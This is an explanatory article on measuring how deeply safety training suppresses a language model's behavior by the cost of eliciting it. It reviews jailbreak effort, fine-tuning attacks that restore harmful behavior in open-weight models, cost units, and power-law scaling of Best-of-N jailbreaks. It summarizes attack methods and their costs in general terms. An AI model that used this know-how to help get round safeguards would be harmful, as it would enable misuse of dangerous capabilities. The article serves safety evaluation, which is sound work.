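# Measuring how deeply a behavior is suppressed in a language model by the cost of eliciting it

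## What does it mean to suppress a behavior rather than remove it?

Developers train large language models to withhold some of what they could produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. This training often suppresses a behavior rather than removing it, meaning that the model stops showing the behavior but keeps the ability to produce it. One proposed measure of how deeply a behavior is suppressed is its elicitation cost, the least effort found so far that makes the model show the behavior at a stated rate. Researchers count this effort in prompt attempts, computation, expert time or further training, and they have not settled on a single standard.

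Two models may both refuse a harmful request when first asked, even though one would answer on the second attempt or after a few small updates to its weights, and the other only after thousands of attempts or updates. An ordinary refusal test gives both models the same score because it puts each request to a model once and counts the refusals.

Real systems differ in how much effort it takes to elicit a suppressed behavior. One way to elicit it is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two systems released six months apart. It timed an expert's search for a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse. The later system took about 40 times as much effort, although the attacks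 worked about equally well once the expert had found them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Both comparisons are of whole systems, so they don't show how much of the increase came from training and how much from other safeguards.

### Training and access

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute each next piece of text. During pretraining, which largely determines the weights, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Most of the model's abilities, including the unwanted ones, come from this stage.

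Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good responses, and training raises the probability of those responses. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Developers can use any of these methods to teach refusal, a reply that declines the request.

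There is a mathematical reason to expect such training to leave old abilities in place. Reinforcement learning on language models usually carries a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Under that penalty, as Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

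Here $p_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to request $x$, $R$ is the score of that response, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential factor is above zero for any finite score, so this training can make a response very rare but not impossible. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer start out equally likely, and the refusal scores higher by $7\beta$. After training, the refusal is about 1,100 times as likely as the harmful answer. Sampling one response will almost never produce the harmful answer, but it still has some probability, which a different prompt or a small change to the weights may raise again. Real training only approximates the formula, and Li and Liu apply it to updates that stay close to the starting model.

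Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each fine-tuning step updates the weights once, using one batch of those examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A less demanding variant, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that the model adds to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so people with modest hardware can alter quite large models.

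Whether someone gets the chance to elicit a suppressed behavior depends on their access to the model. A developer that keeps the weights closed runs the model on its own servers and can monitor and filter inputs and outputs. Outsiders can usually control only the prompt, though some developers also sell fine-tuning. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the weights.

### Absent, suppressed or merely unprompted

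A behavior that never shows up in a test may be absent from the model, present but suppressed, or present but not prompted for. A model that has never written a sonnet during testing may write one as soon as somebody asks, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. When a behavior is suppressed, a plain request fails, and it takes a jailbreak or some fine-tuning to get past the refusal. If the ability is absent, rewording the request doesn't help, and the model has to learn it through further training.

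The terms vary between authors. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has only two categories. It calls an ability "latent" if prompting or steering (direct intervention on a model's internal activity) can bring it out, and "absent" if it needs explicit training. Suppressed and unprompted behaviors both count as latent. Li and Liu use probabilities instead of categories. Some behaviors appear under ordinary sampling, others are rare but appear if enough samples are drawn, and others require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu point out that a language model gives nearly every string of text a probability above zero. "Absent" can therefore only mean out of practical reach for a given budget of sampling, search or training, and a larger budget may bring the behavior within reach.

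We can tell the states apart by how fast the behavior returns. An unprompted behavior needs no change to the weights. A suppressed one tends to come back after little fine-tuning, while an absent one takes as long to learn as any new skill. Before fine-tuning, suppressed and absent behaviors can look identical. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about abilities in general. Fine-tuning that brings out a hidden ability and fine-tuning that teaches a new one can start from the same score, and both can improve it.

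Fast relearning alone is ambiguous, because a model can also learn some new skills quickly. A model may also improve quickly at first because it picks up the expected answer format, an effect that Donoway and colleagues separate from learning the task. Researchers can address this by applying the same retraining to a reference model, either one without the intervention or one that never had the behavior. If the suppressed model acquires the behavior well before a model that never had it, some of the old ability was probably still there.

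According to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026), the ideal reference model would be trained from scratch on text that provably leaves the subject out, but this is too expensive for most researchers. The paper instead tested ten models with questions about invented authors who appear in no training text, and all ten scored zero. This is a clean example of ignorance, but it cannot show how quickly a model ignorant of a real subject would learn it.

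### The wrapper experiments

The idea that fine-tuning hides a model's abilities but leaves them intact goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Other groups were reaching similar conclusions at about the same time. Jain and colleagues wanted models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they worked with very small ones. They made one set by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. They also used a model of about 3 million weights trained on strings from an artificial grammar and, as the most realistic case, a 91-million-weight model trained on children's stories.

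In the grammar experiments, pretraining taught the model to count letters, and in some versions the letter was almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* often or always occurred exactly once more than *a*. When it did, the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining took this shortcut. They did well on strings where it worked, failed on the others, and stopped giving correct counts of *a*.

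The old skill remained in the model. A linear probe, a simple readout trained on a model's intermediate activity, could still recover the count of *a* in most settings. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored correct counting of *a*, and the new skill declined as the old one returned. Jain and colleagues called the small added piece a "wrapper". The fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the original ability to count *a*'s and the wrapper $g$ adds one. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by more than 60%.

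They also retrained the models on the original task, which they called reverse fine-tuning. When pretraining had included plenty of counting of *b*, the models recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 updates. Otherwise, recovery took about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so even the slower models had a head start, though not an enormous one.

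Two further tests come closer to safety training. In one, the researchers trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever a prompt asked for the count of *a*, and the skill still came back about as quickly. The other imitated a jailbreak. The model had learned three different markers for "count" in pretraining, and fine-tuning then used only one of them. When prompted with that marker, the model seemed unable to count *a*. If counting *b* had been common enough in pretraining, though, it still counted *a* perfectly when prompted with either of the other two markers, which fine-tuning had not covered.

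Jain and colleagues used the story model to compare a suppressed ability directly with an absent one. They taught it to write stories with a plot twist and then fine-tuned it to stop. In one version, they removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data and attached the instruction to include a twist to stories that had none. Their reference model had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained both models on stories with twists and used a classifier to estimate how many of the stories each model wrote contained one.

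| Updates of retraining | Twist suppressed | Twist never taught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, no output test could have distinguished the suppressed models from the reference model. After 30 updates the gap was wide, but by 3,000 the reference model had caught up, so a test run only at the end would have missed the difference. The percentages are rough because the classifier was right 92% of the time, and nearly every figure the researchers report for this test is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples of stories. The models' prediction error on twist stories is stronger evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the reference model never reached.

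Summaries of this finding tend to omit that fine-tuning can destroy an ability if the updates are large enough. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, which is common practice. When they fine-tuned the compiled counting model at a much higher rate, they damaged the original skill, and it did not revive. In a different compiled task, large updates also destroyed a sorting step that the new task needed, which may help explain why developers avoid them.

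These were toy models, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents safety training as a possible "wrapper" that covers existing capabilities and that later training on unrelated tasks may accidentally remove. Later training can also suppress safety behavior. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studies models that became less safe after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. This had masked their original safety mechanisms without removing them, and the researchers could reactivate the mechanisms without loss of reasoning performance.

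### Why the difference matters in practice

A developer about to release a model's weights needs to know whether a dangerous ability has been removed or only suppressed, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them and the developer can't recall the copies. Donoway and colleagues observe that a hidden ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often far fewer, while models pretrained without the relevant biology texts resisted for up to 10,000 steps. A developer could not have used a refusal score to tell which of these cases applied.

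Users of a hosted service normally cannot access the weights, so a suppressed ability may be tolerable if reaching it through prompts costs more than a misuser will spend. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That result is censored, meaning that the attacks never succeeded within their budget, so $14,000 is only a lower limit on what those attacks would cost.

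The distinction matters when comparing training methods because a method can look more effective right after training than it really is. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter open model on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to the user's interests. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples cut the rate to 3.83%. A short supervised warm-up followed by reinforcement learning cut it to 3.15%, which is only slightly lower. The researchers then trained both resulting models on 18,000 examples of the insecure code. The rate rose to 14.82% in the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning and to 6.28% in the model that had also received reinforcement learning.

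## How is the cost of eliciting a behavior defined?

Computer security specialists have long measured protection by the effort needed to defeat it, called the work factor. A four-letter password, for example, has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need up to 53 days to try them all, while a program making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. A work factor therefore means little unless we know the attacker's resources. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as the estimated effort or time that an intruder will spend "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources".

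Cryptographers usually measure how hard an algorithm or system is to break by counting the operations needed to break it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls this number *security strength*. The count still depends on the best known attack. The older cipher Triple DES has a 168-bit key, so trying every key would take up to 2¹⁶⁸ operations, but a known attack needs only about 2¹¹².

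A trained model has no key length to start from, so researchers have to measure its resistance by attacking it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers on how to do this for adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. Other researchers had quickly broken most of the published defenses, and the paper attributes much of this to poor testing. Many of the attacks improve an input gradually over many iterations. The paper recommends plotting attack success against the number of iterations and continuing until the curve flattens. If doubling the iterations raises the success rate, the attack was stopped too early. The paper adds that there are few realistic settings in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

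Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, brought the idea of cost to harmful uses of pretrained models. They wanted to raise the computation, data and talent needed to adapt a public model to a harmful task, ideally until a misuser would do better to start from scratch. Their measure is the computation that the pretrained model saves:

$$E^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

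Here $C$ is the computation spent trying training procedures from a family $\mathcal{F}$ until one reaches performance $p$, $\theta$ is the pretrained model, and $\theta^r$ is a reference model with random weights. If the value is zero or below, starting from the pretrained model saves the misuser no computation.

Henderson and colleagues instead measured the reduction in data needed by fixing the number of examples and comparing performance. The task to block was inferring a person's gender from a professional biography. With the original pronouns, a model with random weights could pass 90% accuracy after ten examples, so pretraining gave little advantage for blocking to remove. They therefore replaced the pronouns first. After the blocking procedure, a small language model learned the task about as poorly as the model with random weights, even with a search over 50 fine-tuning trials.

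Two papers measure the cost of reaching harmful behavior in larger language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures it for prompt attacks. It plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request, and reports the computation at which that share first reaches a threshold, usually 50%. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) draws similar "cost curves" for fine-tuning, measuring the harmfulness and general ability of open-weight models at 21 points during training on harmful answers. Most of the defenses it tested delayed the return of harmful behavior but did not prevent it.

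### The threshold and the minimum

These measures differ in detail, but we can put them in a common form. Let $s_a(b)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ after it has used budget $b$. The cost of that attack at threshold $\tau$ is the smallest budget that reaches the threshold:

$$c_a(\tau) = \min\{\, b : s_a(b) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 10 attempts, 45% within 50 and 60% within 100. If those are the only budgets tested, its cost at a 50% threshold is between 51 and 100 attempts.

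A misuser can choose the attack, so the model's own cost is the minimum over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all attacks possible with a given kind of access:

$$C(\tau) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} c_a(\tau)$$

Nobody can compute this directly, since $\mathcal{A}$ includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers test a smaller set $\mathcal{T}$ and report the cheapest attack in it, which gives

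$$\hat{C}(\tau) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{T}} c_a(\tau) \;\ge\; C(\tau)$$

Every measured cost is therefore an upper bound, which testing more attacks can lower but not raise. If three attacks need 400, 90 and 1,500 attempts, the measured cost is 90. If someone then finds an attack that needs 12, the measured cost drops to 12, although the model has not changed.

The bound can fail if the success rates are wrong. A grader that labels harmless answers as harmful may make an attack appear to reach the threshold earlier than it does. Luck can have the same effect when researchers try many attacks on a few requests and keep the best result.

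Attackers can also combine attacks. If one attack works on 45% of requests and a second works on a different 45%, neither reaches a 50% threshold, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 90%. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example by whichever attack does best on it, which catches such cases. A cost measure must treat the combination as a separate attack and add the second attack's cost wherever the first fails, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which will work. It must also count failed trial runs. Henderson and colleagues' formula includes the computation spent searching for a good training procedure, which a step count from the one successful run omits.

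A lower bound on $C(\tau)$ would require a proof that covers every attack in $\mathcal{A}$. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers, but Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs generally cover only limited changes to a specific set of inputs.

### Attacks that run out of budget

A censored result with budget $B$ shows only that $c_a(\tau) > B$ for one attack with one group of settings. It puts no lower limit on $C(\tau)$, because an untested attack may have a much lower cost. A report should therefore give the cost as "more than $B$" and name the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead record the cost as infinite, which is easy to misread. Their attacks had a budget of ten steps, so "infinite" means only that the attack did not reach the threshold within ten steps.

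It also helps to know whether the curve was still rising when the test stopped, because if it was, further effort might have worked on more requests. In one of the researchers' tests, prompts optimized on a small model worked on 15% of requests to a larger one before the curve flattened, so continuing would probably not have helped.

The cost for an individual prompt can also be censored. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) defines this cost as the number of responses a model generates until the first unsafe one. If each response independently has probability $p$ of being unsafe, the average cost is $1/p$. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the paper's example, the average is a million responses. Ten sampled responses will then almost certainly all be safe, which shows only that the cost is more than ten.

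Dropping the unresolved requests leaves only the easy ones and makes the model look weaker than it is. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes repeated prompt attacks with a physical model in which each prompt has a barrier to overcome. With a budget of about 10,000 attempts, a few prompts remained unresolved. The barrier parameter for a Llama model was 2.75 when these prompts were included as lower limits, but 2.05 when they were left out.

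Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, borrows their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It gives the share of requests still resisting at budget $s$ as

$$\hat{S}(s) = \prod_{k \le s} \left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of requests still in the test at budget $k$ and $d_k$ is the number on which the attack first succeeds there. Imagine a test of 100 requests in which the attack succeeds on 20 at the first attempt. The researchers abandon 30 of the remaining 80 for lack of money and continue with 50, of which 10 succeed at the second attempt. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of requests have succeeded by then. Counting the abandoned requests as failures would give 30%, and deleting them would give 43%.

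The estimator assumes that the researchers did not abandon any request because it looked hard or easy. Davidov and colleagues meet a similar condition by fixing the number of responses for each prompt before sampling starts. They then calculate a lower bound on how many responses a new prompt will need before the behavior appears, designed to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The guarantee applies to new prompts drawn from the same source as the tested ones, so it does not cover an attacker who invents a different kind of prompt.

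### What each unit leaves out

A budget can be in any of several units, and the choice can change which of two attacks looks cheaper.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attempts | Inputs tried on the model | Computation and thought behind each input |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Skill, memory, delays, access |
| Fine-tuning steps | Updates to the weights | Batch size and size of each update |
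| Distinct examples | Different training items | Repetition, length, effort of collecting them |
| Tokens | Pieces of text in training | Model size, repetition |
| Trained parameters | Numbers that training may change | Length of training, amount of data |
| Expert hours | Working time | Skill, tools, earlier experience |
| Money | The total bill | What the money bought, and price changes |

Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but some test many more prompts than others. One kind of attack in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests chooses changes to a prompt using the model's gradients, which are also used in training, and scores more than a hundred candidate prompts in a single step. A template attack, which inserts the request into a prewritten text, tries one prompt.

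Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic of a neural network, lets us compare the two attacks on one scale, regardless of hardware. A model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ FLOPs to process one token, a word or piece of a word. Training on that token adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about $4N$ more, for a total of about $6N$. Outsiders often can't make this calculation for a closed model because its developer hasn't published $N$.

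The count also depends on what the researchers include. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the computation used by the judge, a second model that classifies each answer as harmful or not. Their judge has 8 billion weights and processes about 2,000 tokens per answer, while the target model typically generates 180 to 320. By their formula, if the target is the same size as the judge, judging an answer takes several times as much computation as generating it. An attacker who reads the answers instead of using a judge model avoids this extra computation.

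In fine-tuning, steps, examples and tokens are easy to confuse. Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 distinct examples for three epochs, which makes 27,000 presentations, or 3,375 steps at eight examples per step. With one example per step, the same training would have taken 27,000 steps. They varied only how long the attacker trained, so we can't tell from their curves whether 500 distinct examples would have been enough. Their early measurements also need care, because the learning rate rose gradually from zero over the first 337 steps, and an attacker who planned a shorter run could have raised it sooner.

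The number of trained parameters is a better measure of the hardware an attacker needs than of the attacker's effort. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) has few parameters to train, but training it can still take thousands of steps.

Expert hours come closest to the older idea of a work factor, and they include the expert's thinking, which a FLOP count leaves out. This makes Davies's comparison of jailbreak times easy to understand, but it is hard to reproduce because another expert might have needed an hour or a week.

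A cost measured in money can include every expense of eliciting a behavior, provided that the report itemizes them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) itemizes the cost of a search for harmful behavior in Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer. One set of 136 runs cost $387, or $2.85 per run. Running the agent accounted for 63% of the money, and the rest went to rewriting instructions and to grading and summarizing the results.

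*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, each of which works across many requests. The paper explains that this average is a poor guide to an attacker's cost, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and finding a hundred slight variants of it lowers the average without making the first any easier to find. The paper therefore also estimates the cost of finding one.

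### Paying once or paying per request

Fine-tuning is done once, after which the altered model can answer any number of requests, while many prompt attacks must be rerun for each request. Measuring both in FLOPs shows which uses less compute for a given number of requests. The following figures are illustrative, not measured.

Take the training run in Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, three epochs over 9,000 examples, and assume that each example is 200 tokens long. That is 5.4 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning would cost about

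$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.4 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs}$$

For the prompt attack, take $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per request, roughly what the gradient-based attack needed to reach 50% success on two 8-billion-weight models in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests. An ordinary answer of 250 tokens from the fine-tuned model costs only about $4 \times 10^{12}$. If $F$ is the cost of fine-tuning, $p$ the cost of a prompt attack and $i$ the cost of an ordinary answer, the two methods break even at

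$$n^{*} = \frac{F}{p - i} \approx 520 \text{ requests}$$

Below about 500 requests the prompt attack uses less computation, and above that fine-tuning does.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. LoRA would lower it, since LoRA skips calculating updates for the frozen weights and so uses up to about a third less compute than full fine-tuning. An attacker who stopped fine-tuning after one epoch would break even at about 170 requests. But a template attack on one of the same models took about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per request, and fine-tuning would use less compute than that attack only after more than 10,000 requests. The comparison also doesn't match success rates. The prompt attack still fails on half of its requests at this level of compute, so each harmful answer takes about twice the figure used here. The calculation is different for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker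 searches for it once and can then reuse it, much like a fine-tuned model.

This much computation costs very little. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that training a 4-billion-weight model on 320 billion tokens would cost about $26,000 at consumer cloud prices. At the same price per operation, the fine-tuning run above would cost about 90 cents and one gradient-based prompt attack about a fifth of a cent. The price of computation is therefore unlikely to stop someone from misusing an open-weight model of this size. Collecting suitable examples and learning how to train on them probably cost more, but a FLOP count doesn't include those costs.

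### What a measurement has to state

The cost of eliciting a behavior is only usable alongside the success rate that counts as eliciting it. This threshold should suit the misuse in question. Someone who needs a single answer can stop at the first success, while someone running an automated service needs the model to comply nearly every time. Anyone reporting a cost must also specify whether the rate measures success on the first response or within $N$ attempts.

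A cost measurement should include the error rates of the grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automated grader with human labels. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader missed 21 of the 85 responses that people had marked as successful attacks and wrongly passed 4 of the 87 that people had marked as unsuccessful. Missed successes overstate the cost of an attack. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the human-labeled sample contained no successes, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown.

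Attacks on the weights can damage a model's other abilities, and a model that answers harmful requests with nonsense is of no use to a misuser. The definition can take this into account by requiring the model's general ability $k_a(b)$ to stay above a floor $\kappa$:

$$c_a(\tau, \kappa) = \min\{\, b : s_a(b) \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ k_a(b) \ge \kappa \,\}$$

Zloczower and colleagues measured ability with 600 general questions alongside every harmfulness score. They did not set a minimum ability score, so readers have to choose one to turn the curves into a cost.

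The attacker's access determines which attacks belong in $\mathcal{A}$. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. An attack's success rate can also depend on the state in which the target model operates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps each attack fixed and changes only that state. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one other state gave a higher success rate than the standard one.

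A cost of 500 steps shows little about a safeguard if the same attack takes 450 steps on an undefended model. Testing the undefended model also checks the attack, which is probably faulty if it fails there. Where possible, a report should add a model that never had the behavior, to show whether having had it gives the other models a head start, and use the same data, settings and judge for all of them.

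Finally, a report should show the whole curve, because one model can be more resistant than another at small budgets and less resistant at large ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues found this pattern in two versions of the same model. They also report average efficiency, a summary figure based on the area under the curve. It can distinguish between attacks even when they never reach the threshold. The printed formula gives an average success rate, but the paper reports results per trillion FLOPs, so the published values appear to have also been divided by computation. Readers can use the full curve to apply their own threshold and check whether the success rate was still rising when the test ended.

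## How does success grow with the number of prompt attempts?

Prompt attempts are the simplest unit for a cost curve, and elementary probability gives a first guess at the curve's shape. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the refused behavior. ASR@N is the share on which it does so at least once within $N$ attempts. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The attack then fails $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$, and if every request has the same $p$,

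$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses earlier replies to choose the next prompt.

Measured success rates rise far more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of working. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request until one works. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand every answer their automated grader flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100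 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. If every attempt on every request had about a 0.5% chance of working, the attack would also have succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts, but after 10,000 it would have failed on fewer than one request in 10²², rather than the 22% it failed on in the test.

Hughes and colleagues were the first to describe this pattern for jailbreaks. Across many models, and for text, image and audio inputs, they found that

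$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that still fail, so that share falls as a power of $N$. The attacker therefore has to multiply the number of attempts by ten each time to get the same proportional reduction, whereas adding a fixed number would be enough if every attempt on every request had the same chance of success. The researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

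### Why a spread of chances slows the curve

The power law was surprising at first because the simple formula predicts an exponential decline. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by plotting each request in the data of Hughes and colleagues separately. For any single request, the probability that every attempt fails did fall exponentially. The average across requests falls more slowly because some requests are much harder to break than others.

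Success grows more slowly with attempts when requests vary in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. After 100 attempts, the attack will have succeeded on almost all of the easy half and about a tenth of the hard half, so ASR@100 is about 55%. If every request had a 5% chance, ASR@100 would be over 99%.

After $N$ attempts, the attack has probably broken most requests whose chance of success per attempt, $p$, is well above $1/N$, and few of those with $p$ well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/N$. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that if the density of requests near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, the unbroken share falls as $N^{-b}$, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. When $N$ is large, the shape of the curve therefore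 depends almost entirely on the hardest requests.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original tests, where attacks on it succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request to that model within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters. The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a smaller $\alpha$ puts more requests close to zero. Averaging the probability of $N$ failures over this distribution gives

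$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B$ is the Beta function, which makes the total probability equal one. The $N$ failures simply add $N$ to the second parameter, which is why the integral has such a neat answer. For large $N$ it approaches

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

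where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractional numbers. The exponent $b$ in the power law is therefore $\alpha$.

Feng and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation, and the example here uses the same values. These values give an average chance of one in eleven, or about 9%. The table compares this spread of chances with the same 9% chance in every case.

| Attempts | ASR, uniform chance | ASR, Beta spread |
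|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% |

With the uniform chance, the attack reaches 50% success at 8 attempts and 95% at 32. With the spread, it needs 18 attempts for 50% and about 6,600 for 95%. A single-attempt test would give both models the same score.

The attack slows down even though no request gets harder, because each failure is evidence that the request was hard to begin with. In the Beta model, after $N$ failed attempts at a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+N)$. In the example, this probability is 9% at the start, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000.

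The spread also makes the average number of attempts a poor measure of how hard a behavior is to elicit. A request that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Averaging $1/p$ over a Beta distribution gives $(\alpha+\beta-1)/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is above 1. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite because too many requests have a tiny chance of success. Feng and colleagues report that common attacks often have an $\alpha$ below 1.

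In a real test, the average number of attempts is always finite because researchers stop at some limit, but it depends on the limit they choose. In the worked example, an attacker who gives up on a request after 100 attempts makes about 40 attempts per request on average. The average rises to about 170 with a limit of 1,000 and about 700 with a limit of 10,000. The number of attempts needed to succeed on 50% of requests is 18 at all three limits. Researchers should therefore report quantiles, such as the number of attempts needed to succeed on 50% and 95% of requests.

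### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers want to predict the far end of the curve from its beginning. If they have made $M$ attempts on a request and $k$ succeeded, they can estimate its success within any smaller budget exactly. The probability that $N$ attempts picked at random from the $M$ include a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

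Beyond $M$ attempts they need a model of the spread.

One shortcut is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured curve, as Hughes and colleagues did. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize this method because the points on the curve are not independent (they reuse the same attempts), some points are much noisier than others, and the early part of the curve can have a different slope from the later part. Kazdan and Sullivan's team instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request, a few months before Feng and colleagues did the same for jailbreaks.

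Kazdan and colleagues also changed which requests get the attempts. Another attempt at an easy request adds almost no information about success at large budgets, so their procedure sends the next attempt to the request that looks hardest. For a related estimator, they derive an ideal allocation that gives the most attempts to requests with about a $1/(2N)$ chance of success per attempt, where $N$ is the number of attempts the prediction is for. To predict success at 1,000 attempts, a tester would ideally focus on requests that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts, but nobody knows in advance which requests those are.

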